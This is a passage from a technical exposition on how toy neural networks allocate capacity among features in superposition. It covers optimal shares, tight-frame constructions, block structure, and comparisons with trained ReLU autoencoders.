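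The gradual entry is specific to the squared model. When the kurtosis is above 3, a feature enters that model with a capacity and a length that both start at 0. Elhage and colleagues compared the three natural ways to put two features in one dimension in their ReLU model. The best choice switched from discarding a feature to placing it opposite the other one, which raises its capacity from 0 to ½ in one step.

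All of these boundaries are for networks at the lowest possible loss. Shi and colleagues point out that a diagram drawn from trained networks also depends on whether training reaches that optimum.

### Features with different variances and kurtoses

Scherlis and colleagues assume that all features have the same distribution, but real features differ in how often they occur and how strong they are. We can extend the formula to such features by repeating their derivation, though their paper doesn't do this. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0, and feature i has variance σ_i² and kurtosis k_i, the fourth moment divided by σ_i⁴.

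1. **Rescale the features.** As before, divide each feature by its standard deviation σ_i and multiply its embedding vector by σ_i. The target's term v_i x_i² becomes a_i times the square of the rescaled feature, where a_i = v_i σ_i² is the feature's effective importance.

2. **Average the squared error again.** Each rescaled feature has a variance of 1, so the interference terms are unchanged. The penalty for a wrong strength now uses the feature's own kurtosis. In terms of the rescaled vectors, the expected loss is

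   Σ_i (k_i − 1)(n_i − a_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

3. **Solve for the shares.** The loss still splits into one term per feature, and the marginal loss reduction is still 2(n_i / C_i)², so all partly represented features still have the same λ. If every k_i is above 3,

   C_i = (k_i − 1)a_i / ((k_i − 3)λ) − 2 / (k_i − 3)

   with the same clipping, and with λ again chosen so that the shares add up to D.

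A feature now gets a full dimension if a_i is at least λ, whatever its kurtosis. It gets no capacity if (k_i − 1)a_i/2 is at most λ. Higher kurtosis therefore reduces the effective importance a feature needs to get any capacity, but not what it needs to get a full dimension. If two partly represented features have the same effective importance, the one with higher kurtosis gets more capacity. For example, if two features with an effective importance of 1 and kurtoses of 9 and 33 share one dimension, they get 0.44 and 0.56 of it.

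In practice, rare features usually have lower variance as well as higher kurtosis, and the lower variance affects the allocation more. Take two features with v = 1 that are +1 or −1 when active. One is active on 10% of inputs, so it has variance 0.1 and kurtosis 10. The other is active on 1%, so it has variance 0.01 and kurtosis 100. The first small amount of capacity has about the same value for both, since (k_i − 1)a_i/2 is 0.45 for the common feature and 0.495 for the rare one. But the value of additional capacity falls much faster for the rare feature. If the two share one dimension, the common feature gets 0.92 of it and the rare one gets 0.08, with λ = 0.106. This agrees in direction with Guo and colleagues' prediction for the ReLU model.

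If one feature has a kurtosis below 3 and the others have a kurtosis above 3, the loss is no longer convex in the shares, and searching for λ alone can give the wrong allocation. The problem is still convex once we fix the low-kurtosis feature's share, so we can try a range of values from 0 to 1 for that share, divide the rest of the budget among the other features as before, and keep the allocation with the lowest total loss.

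## Building an embedding that gives each feature its share

The formula for the shares assumes that each feature's length and capacity are independent, but in a real embedding they aren't. The allocation therefore predicts something about networks only if some weight matrix W gives every feature the right share and the right length at once.

### Solving first and checking afterwards

Scherlis and colleagues minimize the loss first and look for a suitable W afterwards, a strategy they call "ask forgiveness rather than permission". The first step solves what optimization researchers call a relaxation of the original problem. The relaxation allows every combination of capacities and lengths that a real W can have, plus some that no W can, so no embedding can have a lower loss than the relaxed minimum. Any W that reaches this minimum is therefore optimal.

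The check failed earlier for two features with capacities of 0.8 and 0.2 in one dimension, because their best lengths didn't fit those capacities. It succeeds at the optimal division because all partly represented features have the same length ratio λ. Their squared lengths, n_i = λC_i, are therefore proportional to their capacities, and vectors with such lengths can always share a space efficiently.

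A feature with a full dimension is perpendicular to all the others, so its vector can have any length, including the best one, n_i = v_i. A feature with no capacity has a vector of length zero.

The argument also holds when features have different variances and kurtoses, as long as every kurtosis is above 3, because the partly represented features still share the same λ. If all features have the same kurtosis and it is 3 or less, the D most important features get one neuron each.

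### The weights for the five-feature example

With importances of 4, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, two dimensions and a kurtosis of 9, the shares were 1, 0.467, 0.467, 0.067 and 0, and λ was 5/3. Feature 1 has a squared length of 4. The squared lengths of features 2, 3 and 4 are 5/3 times their shares, or 0.778, 0.778 and 0.111. These three features share one dimension, so each needs only a single nonzero weight, the square root of its squared length:

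| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.333 | 0 |

Feature 1 doesn't overlap with any other feature, so its capacity is 1. Features that lie in a single dimension divide it in proportion to their squared lengths, which add up to 1.667 for features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 2 therefore gets 0.778/1.667 = 0.467 of the dimension, feature 3 gets the same, and feature 4 gets 0.111/1.667 = 0.067.

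The loss can also be computed from these weights without using capacity. The errors in strength, n_i − v_i, are 0, −0.222, −0.222, −0.389 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 0.26, which contributes 8 × 0.26 = 2.08 to the loss. Interference within neuron 2 contributes another 3.11. The total is 5.19, equal to the relaxed minimum, so no 2 × 5 matrix has a lower loss.

Only the size of an overlap matters in this model, so features 2 and 3 could equally well point in opposite directions, with weights of 0.882 and −0.882.

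### Three features in two dimensions

When features share a single dimension, finding the weights only takes square roots. A block of two or more dimensions also requires choosing suitable angles between the vectors. Suppose three features with a kurtosis of 9 and importances of 0.925, 0.775 and 0.55 share two dimensions. The formula gives λ = 1 and shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4.

The construction starts with what each feature lacks. The shares fall short of 1 by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and these shortfalls add up to 1. So u = (√0.1, √0.3, √0.6) = (0.316, 0.548, 0.775) is a vector of length 1. Now choose two more vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to u and to each other, and use them as the rows of W:

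| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.949 | −0.183 | −0.258 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.816 | −0.577 |
| Squared length of column | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Together with u, these rows form a 3 × 3 orthogonal matrix, so every column of that matrix also has length 1. Each column of W therefore has a squared length of 1 minus the square of the corresponding entry of u, which is the share we want for that feature. Since λ = 1, this share is also the squared length the column needs.

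The squared dot products are 0.03 between features 1 and 2, 0.06 between features 1 and 3, and 0.18 between features 2 and 3. So feature 1 has a capacity of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.03 + 0.06) = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for feature 2 and 0.4 for feature 3. The loss is 1.31, compared with 2.42 if the network dropped feature 3 and gave the other two a dimension each.

The angles are 103 degrees between features 1 and 2, 114 degrees between features 1 and 3, and 143 degrees between features 2 and 3. Feature 1, which has the largest share, is the closest to perpendicular to the others. The shorter vectors for features 2 and 3 lie nearer to a common line, which balances the longer vector for feature 1.

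### Building an embedding for any division

Scherlis and colleagues proved that such a matrix exists for every list of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to D. The main tool is a rotation that mixes two columns. It replaces columns a and b with

a cos θ + b sin θ and b cos θ − a sin θ

This differs from rotating the embedding space, which turns all the vectors together and leaves every overlap unchanged. Mixing columns changes the lengths and overlaps of the two features, but it has three useful properties:

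- Rows that start with length 1 and perpendicular to one another stay that way, because every row undergoes the same rotation in two of its N coordinates.
- The squared lengths of the two columns keep the same total.
- As θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the two columns exchange lengths, so each passes through every length in between.

We can use this rotation to build the matrix directly:

1. Give D features a neuron each with a weight of 1, and give the other N − D features zero vectors. The squared lengths are now D ones and N − D zeros.
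2. Choose a column whose squared length is above its target share and another whose squared length is below. Rotate the pair until one of them reaches its target, and leave that column alone from then on.
3. If the other column is still too long, pair it next with a zero column. If it is too short, pair it with an untouched column of length 1. Such a partner always exists, because the squared lengths and the targets both add up to D.
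4. Repeat until every column has its target length. This takes at most N − 1 rotations, since each one finishes at least one column and the last finishes two.

For shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, two rotations are enough:

| Step | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 |
| Rotate columns 1 and 3 by 18.4° | (0.949, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.316, 0) | 0.9, 1, 0.1 |
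| Rotate columns 2 and 3 by 35.3° | (0.949, 0) | (−0.183, 0.816) | (−0.258, −0.577) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 |

The result is the same matrix as before.

The squared lengths n_i are also the capacities. The rows of the finished matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so WWᵀ is the identity matrix. The denominator of the capacity formula, w_iᵀWWᵀw_i, is then n_i, and the capacity is n_i²/n_i = n_i. Multiplying the matrix by √λ makes the squared lengths λC_i, as the optimum requires, without changing any capacity.

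The original proof combines the same rotation with shortfalls. If two shares add up to at most 1, it merges them into one, solves the shorter problem, and splits the merged column by rotating it against a zero column. If every pair of shares adds up to more than 1, it switches to the shortfalls, where every pair adds up to less than 1. For shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the proof switches to the shortfalls 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and merges them into a single share of 1. Undoing the merges gives the vector u, and undoing the switch gives the two rows perpendicular to it.

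### The Schur–Horn theorem and tight frames

This existence result is a special case of the much older Schur–Horn theorem, which determines the possible diagonals of a symmetric matrix with given nonnegative eigenvalues. *A generalized Schur-Horn theorem and optimal frame completions* (Fickus, Marks and Poteet, 2014) explains that a matrix with a given diagonal and given eigenvalues exists exactly when the diagonal entries have the same total as the eigenvalues and, for every j, the sum of the j largest diagonal entries is no more than the sum of the j largest eigenvalues.

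The theorem applies here to the N × N matrix WᵀW, where W is an embedding whose D rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the shares, and its eigenvalues are D ones and N − D zeros. The first condition therefore requires the shares to add up to D, and the second holds whenever no share is above 1. So, by the theorem, every division that uses the whole budget is possible.

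Mathematicians who study frames, which are sets of vectors that span a space, use the theorem to determine which vector lengths are possible in a tight frame. The embeddings of shared features above are tight frames because WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Engineers value tight frames of equal-length vectors because they are robust to noise and to the loss of some measurements.

Horn's original proof didn't show how to construct the matrix. *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths* (Cahill, Fickus and colleagues, 2011) reports that many later methods rotate pairs of coordinates, but that earlier constructions produced only some of the possible solutions. The paper's method produces all of them. It adds the vectors one at a time and chooses in advance how the eigenvalues of WWᵀ will grow at each step.

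There are usually many solutions. Cahill and colleagues note that for N vectors of length 1 in D dimensions, the tight frames form a family with (D − 1)(N − D − 1) free parameters, not counting rotations of the whole arrangement. Three vectors in a plane have 0 free parameters, so the triangle is essentially the only solution. Five vectors in a plane have 2, so the regular pentagon is one of infinitely many solutions. Another combines a triangle with a perpendicular pair, and each vector again has a capacity of ⅖. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, there are 10,701 free parameters.

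In the squared model, all the arrangements in such a family have the same loss, because the loss depends only on lengths and capacities. The model therefore predicts how much capacity each feature gets, but not how the features are arranged. Ivanov and colleagues make a related point about the ReLU model, where the eight corners of a cube and the eight corners of a square antiprism all have capacity ⅜, but only the antiprism persists in training.

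### Why every efficient embedding consists of blocks

The five-feature example has two separate parts, one for feature 1 and one for features 2 to 4. Scherlis and colleagues proved that every efficient embedding has this kind of structure. Leaving aside zero vectors, its features fall into blocks that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. Within each block, the embedding is semi-orthogonal up to scale, meaning that in suitable coordinates its rows are perpendicular and have equal length.

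Each block b thus has its own length ratio λ_b, with n_i = λ_b C_i for every feature in it. The shares in the block add up to the dimension of its subspace. Conversely, any arrangement of such blocks that fills the space is efficient, whatever the scale of each block.

Ivanov and colleagues gave a version of this theorem in terms of the eigenvectors of F = WWᵀ, the matrix from the budget proof. An eigenvector of F is a direction that F only stretches, and an eigenspace contains all the eigenvectors with one eigenvalue. They proved that if the capacities add up to the rank of W, every feature lies in a single eigenspace of F. The proof has three steps:

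1. By the budget proof, the capacities can reach this total only if Fw_i is a multiple of w_i for every represented feature. Each w_i is then an eigenvector.
2. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. Features in different eigenspaces therefore don't interfere.
3. Within one eigenspace, F multiplies every vector by the same number, which makes the features there a tight frame. If the eigenvalue is c, the capacity formula becomes C_i = n_i²/(c n_i) = n_i/c. The eigenvalue is the block's length ratio.

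The original proof reaches the same conclusion by comparing G = WᵀW with P, the matrix that projects onto the row space of G. In an efficient embedding, each row i of G must equal μ_i times row i of P, for some number μ_i. Both matrices are symmetric, so the overlap between features i and j, G_ij, equals both μ_i P_ij and μ_j P_ij. If μ_i and μ_j differ, P_ij must be zero, so the features don't overlap.

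For example, Elhage and colleagues' arrangement of a triangle and a perpendicular opposite pair has eigenvalues of 3/2 in the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's line. When the vectors have length 1, each feature's capacity is the reciprocal of the corresponding eigenvalue, so it is ⅔ for features in the triangle and ½ for features in the pair.

The earlier inefficient embedding, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), violates the condition. F has eigenvalues of 2 and 1, and feature 1 has half of its squared length in each eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues show that the capacity is then n_i divided by the weighted average of the eigenvalues, which is 1/1.5 = ⅔ for feature 1.

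An eigenspace can contain more than one block. If the opposite pair in the previous example shrank until each vector's squared length was ¾, the pair's eigenvalue would fall to 3/2, the same as the triangle's. All five features would then lie in one eigenspace, although the pair and the triangle still wouldn't interfere. To find the smallest blocks, it is safer to group features connected by chains of nonzero overlaps.

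### One large block or many small ones

An efficient embedding can put all its sharing features in one block or divide them among several, and the choice affects both shares and lengths.

In one large block, the shares can be any values between 0 and 1 that add up to the block's dimension, but they determine all the lengths apart from a common scale. With several small blocks, the shares in each block must add up to a whole number, but each block has its own scale, so features with the same share can have different lengths if they are in different blocks.

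The shares in a block must add up to a whole number, so all but one of them can vary independently. Each block also has one free scale. N features that share dimensions, grouped into B blocks, therefore have N − B free shares and B free scales. The total is N however the features are grouped, so each additional block replaces one free share with one free scale.

The squared model doesn't need separate scales, because all partly represented features have the same length ratio at the optimum, but it does need free shares. Shares of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 2, but no smaller group of them adds up to 1, so the four features must form a single block. Scherlis and colleagues write that their model always has one large shared block. This is generally true, but there are exceptions when some of the shares add up to a whole number. For example, four equally important features in two dimensions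 have half a dimension each, and two perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors do as well as any single block of four.

Splitting a block also sometimes raises the loss only slightly. In the example with shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, feature 1 could have a dimension to itself while features 2 and 3 share the other, with 0.64 going to feature 2 and 0.36 to feature 3. The loss would rise from 1.31 to 1.34, about 2%.

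The lengths of the embedding vectors matter differently in the ReLU model. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that one large block would restrict these lengths too much, and that scaling smaller blocks separately is worth losing the freedom to choose each feature's share. They offer this as an explanation, without proof, for the opposite pairs and triangles in Elhage and colleagues' networks.

A feature can also leave a block gradually. As its importance grows relative to the others, its vector gets longer compared with theirs and turns closer to perpendicular to them. When its share reaches 1, it forms its own block, and its length can then change without affecting any share. If its importance falls instead, its vector shrinks to zero.

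Block size affects how easily individual neurons can be interpreted. Suppose a layer represents 60 features in 30 dimensions as opposite pairs. Some rotation of the space lines up each pair with one neuron, so every neuron responds to just two features. No rotation can do this if the 60 features form one large block. A neuron is unaffected by a feature only if the neuron's axis is perpendicular to that feature's vector. If every 30 of the vectors are linearly independent, an axis can be perpendicular to at most 29 of them, so each neuron responds to at least 31 features.

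The three-feature block is a small example of this. Neuron 2 doesn't respond to feature 1, but neuron 1 responds to all three features. No rotation can give each neuron a feature it doesn't respond to, because those two features would have to be perpendicular, and no two features in this block are.

Small blocks make a simple description possible, but it may not be visible in the neurons. Rotating the space leaves the squared model's loss unchanged, so training doesn't push the blocks to line up with the neurons. A network made entirely of opposite pairs could still have neurons that each respond to dozens of features. A researcher who knows which column belongs to which feature can find the pairs from the overlaps in WᵀW and then rotate the space to align them with the neurons.

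## Checking the predictions against trained toy models

The construction proves that some weight matrix has the best shares, but it doesn't show that training finds that matrix. Gradient descent starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, so it could stop elsewhere. A network with a different loss might also divide its dimensions according to different curves. Researchers have tested both possibilities by training toy models and measuring the resulting capacities.

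### What to compare

In a toy model, the researcher can calculate every capacity from the overlaps in WᵀW. Trained capacities rarely reach exactly 0 or 1, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The researcher also needs each feature vector's squared length, because capacity alone doesn't show whether a vector's length is almost zero.

| What to measure | Prediction | Where the prediction comes from |
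|---|---|---|
| Sum of the capacities | D | General rule, if more capacity never raises the loss |
| Groups of features | Some at 0, some at 1, others in between | General rule |
| Order by importance | A more important feature never gets less capacity | Squared model |
| Effect of sparsity | No sharing below a kurtosis of 3, and a widening band of sharing above it | Squared model |
| Equally important features | D/N each if kurtosis is above 3 | Squared model |
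| Ratio of squared length to capacity | The same for all partly represented features | Squared model |

The last column matters when a test fails. If a ReLU network violates a prediction in one of the lower four rows, the curves from the squared model don't describe that network, but the allocation rule may still hold with different curves.

The tests also differ in how informative they are. For instance, the feature capacities can sum to D whether D features each get a dedicated dimension, all features get equal shares, or the allocation is somewhere in between.

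### One unusual feature among six

Scherlis and colleagues trained small networks on six features, five of them equally important. They varied the importance of the sixth feature and the sparsity of all six, and plotted the sixth feature's capacity after training. For three squaring neurons, the plot matched the shape of the phase diagram calculated from the formula. As the sixth feature's importance rose, its capacity jumped from 0 to 1 when features were dense, but passed through intermediate values when they were sparse, as the feature shared dimensions with others.

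They then replaced the square with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth function that closely resembles ReLU. They changed both the network and the target, so a ReLU network, for example, had to imitate a weighted sum of ReLUs. They trained versions with three and with five dimensions, and all showed the same general pattern, with a sharp jump at mild sparsity and a smoother transition at higher sparsity. The formula doesn't cover ReLU or GeLU, so this agreement suggests that the overall pattern doesn't depend on the squares. It is weaker evidence about the exact threshold. Şimşek and colleagues' results with Gaussian inputs suggest that the threshold can move when the activation changes.

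The Anthropic autoencoder, which has to reconstruct every feature, behaved differently when Scherlis and colleagues trained it in the same way:

- Its region of sharing was wider.
- Over a large part of that region, the sixth feature's capacity stayed close to ½ instead of rising steadily. To make this plateau visible, the researchers replaced the contour line at 0.5 with two lines, at 0.47 and 0.53.
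- In three dimensions, the sixth feature still shared when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This didn't happen in five dimensions, or in the Redwood model.

Scherlis and colleagues attributed the plateau to opposite pairs, which fits the different ways importance enters the two models. In the Redwood model, v_i is part of the target, so a more important feature needs a longer vector, which also gives it more of a shared dimension. In the autoencoder, importance only weights the errors. The network has to return every feature at its original strength, so a feature active alone needs a squared length of 1, whatever its importance.

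Two opposite vectors of length 1 have half a dimension each. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 would require squared lengths in the ratio 3 to 2, such as 1 and ⅔. The network would then understate the second feature by a third whenever it appeared. Raising the first feature's importance doesn't make this split worthwhile, because that feature already has the right length.

A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests why even a very important feature shares dimensions with other features when there are only three. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V.

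1. **Three opposite pairs.** A pair causes errors only when both of its features are active, which has probability p². The important feature therefore adds a loss proportional to Vp².
2. **A dedicated dimension for the important feature.** The other five features then have two dimensions between them. If they form a pentagon, each overlaps positively with two neighbors. A negative bias can remove most of this interference, but it also weakens the real signals. The pentagon therefore causes errors even when only one feature is active, and its loss is proportional to p.

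The dedicated dimension is better only if Vp² is large compared with p, so the importance at which the network should switch grows roughly as 1/p. Based on the calculated losses, the switch should occur at an importance of about 50 if features are active 1% of the time, and about 500 if they are active 0.1% of the time. In the squared model, by contrast, a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the other five never shares a dimension.

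With five dimensions, giving the important feature its own dimension leaves four for the other five features, which fit if two of them share a dimension as an opposite pair. Some pair has to share in any case, and pairing two ordinary features adds the least loss. This agrees with the five-dimensional networks, which did not show the effect.

The labels on these plots are inconsistent, which matters when comparing them with the formula. A reader asked online which labels were correct, because the figure, its caption and the text disagreed, and the March 2025 version still contains a discrepancy. Its text describes networks with six features in three and in five dimensions, but the caption describes the displayed plots of the Redwood model as five features in three dimensions. This is probably a slip for six in three, since the same sentence compares only six-feature networks. The general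 shape is the same either way, but the numbers differ; with five features in three dimensions, the limit would be 2 instead of 2.5.

### Whether the shares add up to the width

Six features are too few to show whether large networks waste capacity. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 ReLU autoencoders, each with 1,024 equally important and equally sparse features. They used 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity, from always active to absent 99% of the time, with two random seeds for each combination. In every network, the capacities added up to approximately the width, with the largest shortfall when features were very sparse.

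This supports the assumption that a ReLU network gains from using its whole budget, but the test is much stricter for wide networks than for narrow ones. The capacities of N random unit vectors in D dimensions add up to about ND/(N + D − 1). For 1,024 vectors in 16 dimensions, that is 98.6% of the budget, so a network this narrow could pass the test without having learned anything. In 512 dimensions, random vectors use only two-thirds of the budget. The results for wide networks are more informative because training must have arranged their vectors to overlap less than random ones.

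Ivanov and colleagues also tested whether capacity is proportional to squared length within each block, as it must be in an efficient embedding. They grouped about 3.3 million features by the eigenspace in which each mainly lay and fitted a straight line to each group. The slope should be 1 divided by the eigenvalue. The relationship was tighter for denser features, while some very sparse ones spread over many eigenspaces.

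They attributed this to the strength of the interference. Dense features are often active together, so any avoidable overlap adds a lot to the loss. Very sparse features are rarely active together, so removing the last of their overlap lowers the loss less. Proportionality follows from efficiency by the block theorem, so this test isn't a second confirmation of the allocation rule, but it shows that a small shortfall in the total can leave a few features far from the ideal block structure.

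Neither test reveals how the budget divides among features, since the same total could come from 1,024 small shares or from 500 larger ones.

### Equal features that get unequal shares

The squared model predicts that equally important features get equal shares of capacity if their kurtosis is above 3. But Guo and colleagues found that narrow ReLU autoencoders give some of 10,000 identical features almost no length, as described earlier.

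To count the represented features, they used the formula

r = (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_N)² / (n_1² + n_2² + … + n_N²)

where n_i is again the squared length of feature i's vector. If some number of vectors have the same length and the others are zero, r equals that number. As the researchers widened the network, r rose continuously until it reached 10,000. They called the smallest width at which the lengths form a single group the critical width, and found that it grows approximately as

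Ē log(N/Ē)

where Ē is the average number of features active at the same time. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, this expression is about 265. In their experiments with these numbers, they treated widths of 350 and above as fully represented.

If the ReLU loss were a sum of identical, strictly convex curves, one for each feature's capacity, equal shares would be the only optimum. These networks split capacity unequally, so if they came close to the optimum, the ReLU loss can't have that form. This is an inference and not a result from the paper.

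Guo and colleagues derived an approximate loss that suggests a different shape for the curve. Their calculation doesn't use capacity curves, but we can restate it in terms of them in four steps. Let p = Ē/N be the probability that a feature is active. The constants below are for their distribution, in which active features take values between 0 and 2.

1. **The loss from an omitted feature.** This is about B = 4p/3, and it doesn't depend on the width.
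2. **The loss from a represented feature.** This is proportional to r/D, the number of represented features per dimension. If r features divide D dimensions equally, each has capacity C = D/r, so the loss per feature is A/C, where A = ⅔ p² log(1/p).
3. **The combined curve.** A feature adds the smaller of B and A/C to the loss. The curve is flat at B until C reaches A/B, because such a small share brings more interference than it is worth. Beyond that point it falls, steeply at first and then more slowly.
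4. **The best division.** Each represented feature with capacity C lowers the loss by B − A/C, so each unit of capacity lowers it by (B − A/C)/C. This is largest at C = 2A/B. If D/N is smaller than 2A/B, the best division gives some features exactly this share and the others nothing. If D/N is larger, every feature gets D/N.

The split should therefore disappear when D = 2NA/B. Substituting A and B gives D = Ē log(N/Ē), the same critical width the researchers obtained directly. For 50 active features out of 10,000, each feature's best share at that width is about 0.027 of a dimension, or almost 38 features per dimension on average.

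Returns here first increase and then diminish. The general allocation rule already covers this case, so it can explain the split once a different curve replaces the squared model's. Guo and colleagues pointed out that the critical width is twice the width at which including a feature is exactly as good as omitting it, because a newly included feature also interferes with all the others. The new feature takes its capacity from features that already had some.

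The formula assumes many active features, many more dimensions than active features, and many more features than dimensions. It also predicts that the number of represented features per dimension stays constant below the critical width. In the trained networks, this number varied and was highest near the transition, so the formula's simple curve describes the transition better than the region below it.

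Above the critical width, equal features appear to get equal capacity. The evidence comes from a variant of the network in which Guo and colleagues forced all vectors to have the same length but left their directions to be learned. In the fully represented phase, the variant's loss, vector lengths and biases were very close to those of the ordinary network. The average squared overlap between its vectors, scaled to length 1, reached the lowest possible value, (N − D)/(D(N − 1)). Vectors of equal length reach this value only if they form a tight frame, so every feature has capacity D/N and the total is D.

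For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 0.0009, and random vectors average 0.001. The difference is only 10%, but the researchers could see it clearly in the spread of the interference, so training had improved on the random arrangement it started from.

The same transition limits what we can conclude from the capacity totals of Ivanov and colleagues. In their sparsest networks, about 10 of the 1,024 features were active at a time, so the approximate formula gives a critical width of about 47. Their two narrowest widths, 16 and 32, are below this, so networks of those widths may well have omitted many features while still using almost the whole budget.

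### Features that occur at different rates

Features can differ in frequency as well as importance. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th most common of the 10,000 features proportional to i to the power −0.2. With an average of 10 active features, the most common one appeared about five times as often as the average feature.

Narrow networks were more likely to represent the common features and omit the rare ones. Wide networks represented all the features, and the common ones occupied more dimensions than the rare ones at every width tested. The researchers' approximate theory predicted the direction of this effect but overestimated its size. They expected this because the theory assumes that frequencies differ only slightly. More unequal frequencies also raised the critical width, because the rarest features were the last to be worth including. The total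 loss was lower when frequencies were more unequal.

The squared model also gives common features larger shares when it is extended to features with different variances. But in a shared block of the squared model, a feature with a larger share has a longer vector, whereas the more common features in the ReLU networks had shorter vectors.

The difference arises because a negative bias removes small false signals but also weakens real ones, and a slightly longer vector makes up for this loss. A common feature that occupies more dimensions receives less interference, so it needs a less negative bias and less extra length.

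The scaled leverage scores that Guo and colleagues used do not account for length, but capacity depends on it. The capacities of common features must therefore have risen by less than these scores did.

The division between represented and omitted features remained clear as long as the exponent was no steeper than about −1. In an experiment with an exponent of −2 and one active feature on average, the lengths decreased continuously from common to rare features, with no gap. The number of features counted as omitted then depends on where the researcher puts the cutoff.

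### Wrong predictions and incomplete training

If a trained network differs from the prediction, either the prediction wasn't the optimum or training didn't reach the optimum. We can often tell which by using the rotation method to build a weight matrix with the predicted shares, giving it the best biases, and comparing its loss with the trained network's loss on the same inputs.

- **If the trained network has the lower loss**, the predicted embedding isn't optimal, however well or badly training worked.
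- **If the trained network has the higher loss**, training fell short. The prediction could still be wrong, because a third embedding might be better than both.
- **If the losses are equal**, the two embeddings are equally good, as with different tight frames in the squared model.

It also helps to start training from the predicted matrix. If the loss then falls steadily and the shares change, the prediction wasn't even a local optimum.

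The fully represented networks of Guo and colleagues illustrate the first case. Their trained loss was slightly lower than the theory predicted, so incomplete training can't be the explanation. The researchers traced most of the gap to their assumption that interference follows a Gaussian distribution. In networks whose width was a sizable fraction of the number of features, the distribution was lopsided, with fewer of the large positive values that get past the negative bias and the ReLU. When they used the measured overlaps in place of the Gaussian, the predicted loss matched the trained loss.

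These networks had already reached the minimum average squared overlap and couldn't gain capacity, so they lowered the loss by changing the signs and sizes of individual overlaps. Two embeddings with identical capacities can therefore have different losses in a ReLU network, so no formula based on capacity alone can predict the loss exactly.

A prediction can also fail because it omits a possible solution. Elhage and colleagues considered three ways to put two features in one dimension. Shi and colleagues point to a comment published with that work, in which Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version of the network without a bias. McGrath found a fourth solution, with both weights near 0.71, when the features are important and seldom absent.

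The advantage is easy to verify for two equally important features that are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With both weights at 0.71, the network returns the average of the two values for each feature, and the expected loss is 1/12. Keeping one feature gives a loss of ⅓, and so does the opposite pair. (If the network has a bias, it can guess the average value of the discarded feature, and keeping one feature then also gives 1/12.)

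This solution and an opposite pair have the same capacities, so a phase diagram colored by capacity would show them as one region. A researcher has to look at the signs of the overlaps to tell them apart.

Training can also miss the optimum with little effect on the loss. In the narrow networks of Guo and colleagues, the best output for an omitted feature is its average value, which requires a small positive bias, but the trained biases were usually negative. A negative bias makes the ReLU return 0 on every input, so the gradient that could correct the bias is also 0. With 50 of 10,000 features active, this error adds only about 0.4% to the loss from an omitted feature.

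The same mechanism could in principle cause the split between represented and omitted features, if training silenced some features early and couldn't bring them back. Several results count against this:

- Every vector started with length 1, and random vectors that greatly outnumber the dimensions all have capacities close to D/N. Training therefore began near the equal division and moved away from it.
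- Training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 didn't change the results.
- In the settings that the researchers repeated with ten random seeds, the fraction of represented features barely varied.
- Their approximate loss, which compares different numbers of represented features without any training, has its minimum close to the number found in trained networks.

The last result is the strongest evidence that the split is optimal, because the other three would also hold if every run converged to the same suboptimal split. But it depends on an approximation, so the evidence is good but not a proof.

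Failures of training are clearer in networks with at least as many dimensions as features, where the allocation rule gives every feature its own dimension. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which features shared neurons anyway. Random initial weights happened to favor the same neuron for several features, and regularization or noise that encouraged sparse activity then preserved the sharing. Since a shortage of capacity didn't cause it, a formula for dividing scarce dimensions can't predict it. Repeating the training with other seeds should help identify such cases, because the features that share a neuron by accident would change from run to run.

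## Using the analysis when its assumptions do not hold

The formulas for each feature's share assume that features are independent, that the loss is a squared error, that features outnumber dimensions, and that the researcher knows what the features are. Real networks rarely meet all of these conditions. The limit on total capacity still holds, because it applies to any set of vectors, but the shares and the marginal values can change.

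### Features that occur together

Independence removed most of the terms in the derivation of the expected loss. Scherlis and colleagues don't work out the dependent case, but their derivation extends to it with one more quantity. Let c_ij be the covariance of x_i² and x_j². It is positive if features i and j tend to be active on the same inputs and negative if they tend to avoid each other. Suppose also that reversing the sign of any one feature leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so that products with an odd power of a feature still average to zero. The expected loss is then

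(k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² + Σ_{i≠j} c_ij [(n_i − v_i)(n_j − v_j) + 2(w_i · w_j)²]

The new last sum has two effects. First, it makes the penalty for an overlap proportional to 1 + c_ij. For two features that are never active together, 1 + c_ij is 0, so their overlap adds nothing to the loss. This is why one neuron could compute x_1² + x_2² exactly for such features in the earlier example.

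Second, errors in strength can now offset each other. Suppose two features of importance 1 are always active on the same 10% of inputs, each with the value +3.16 or −3.16. Their squares are always equal, so a neuron with a squared length of 2 that reads only feature 1 reproduces the target with zero loss, even though feature 2 has no capacity.

Capacity therefore no longer determines the loss. It counts all overlaps equally, while the loss depends on which features overlap.

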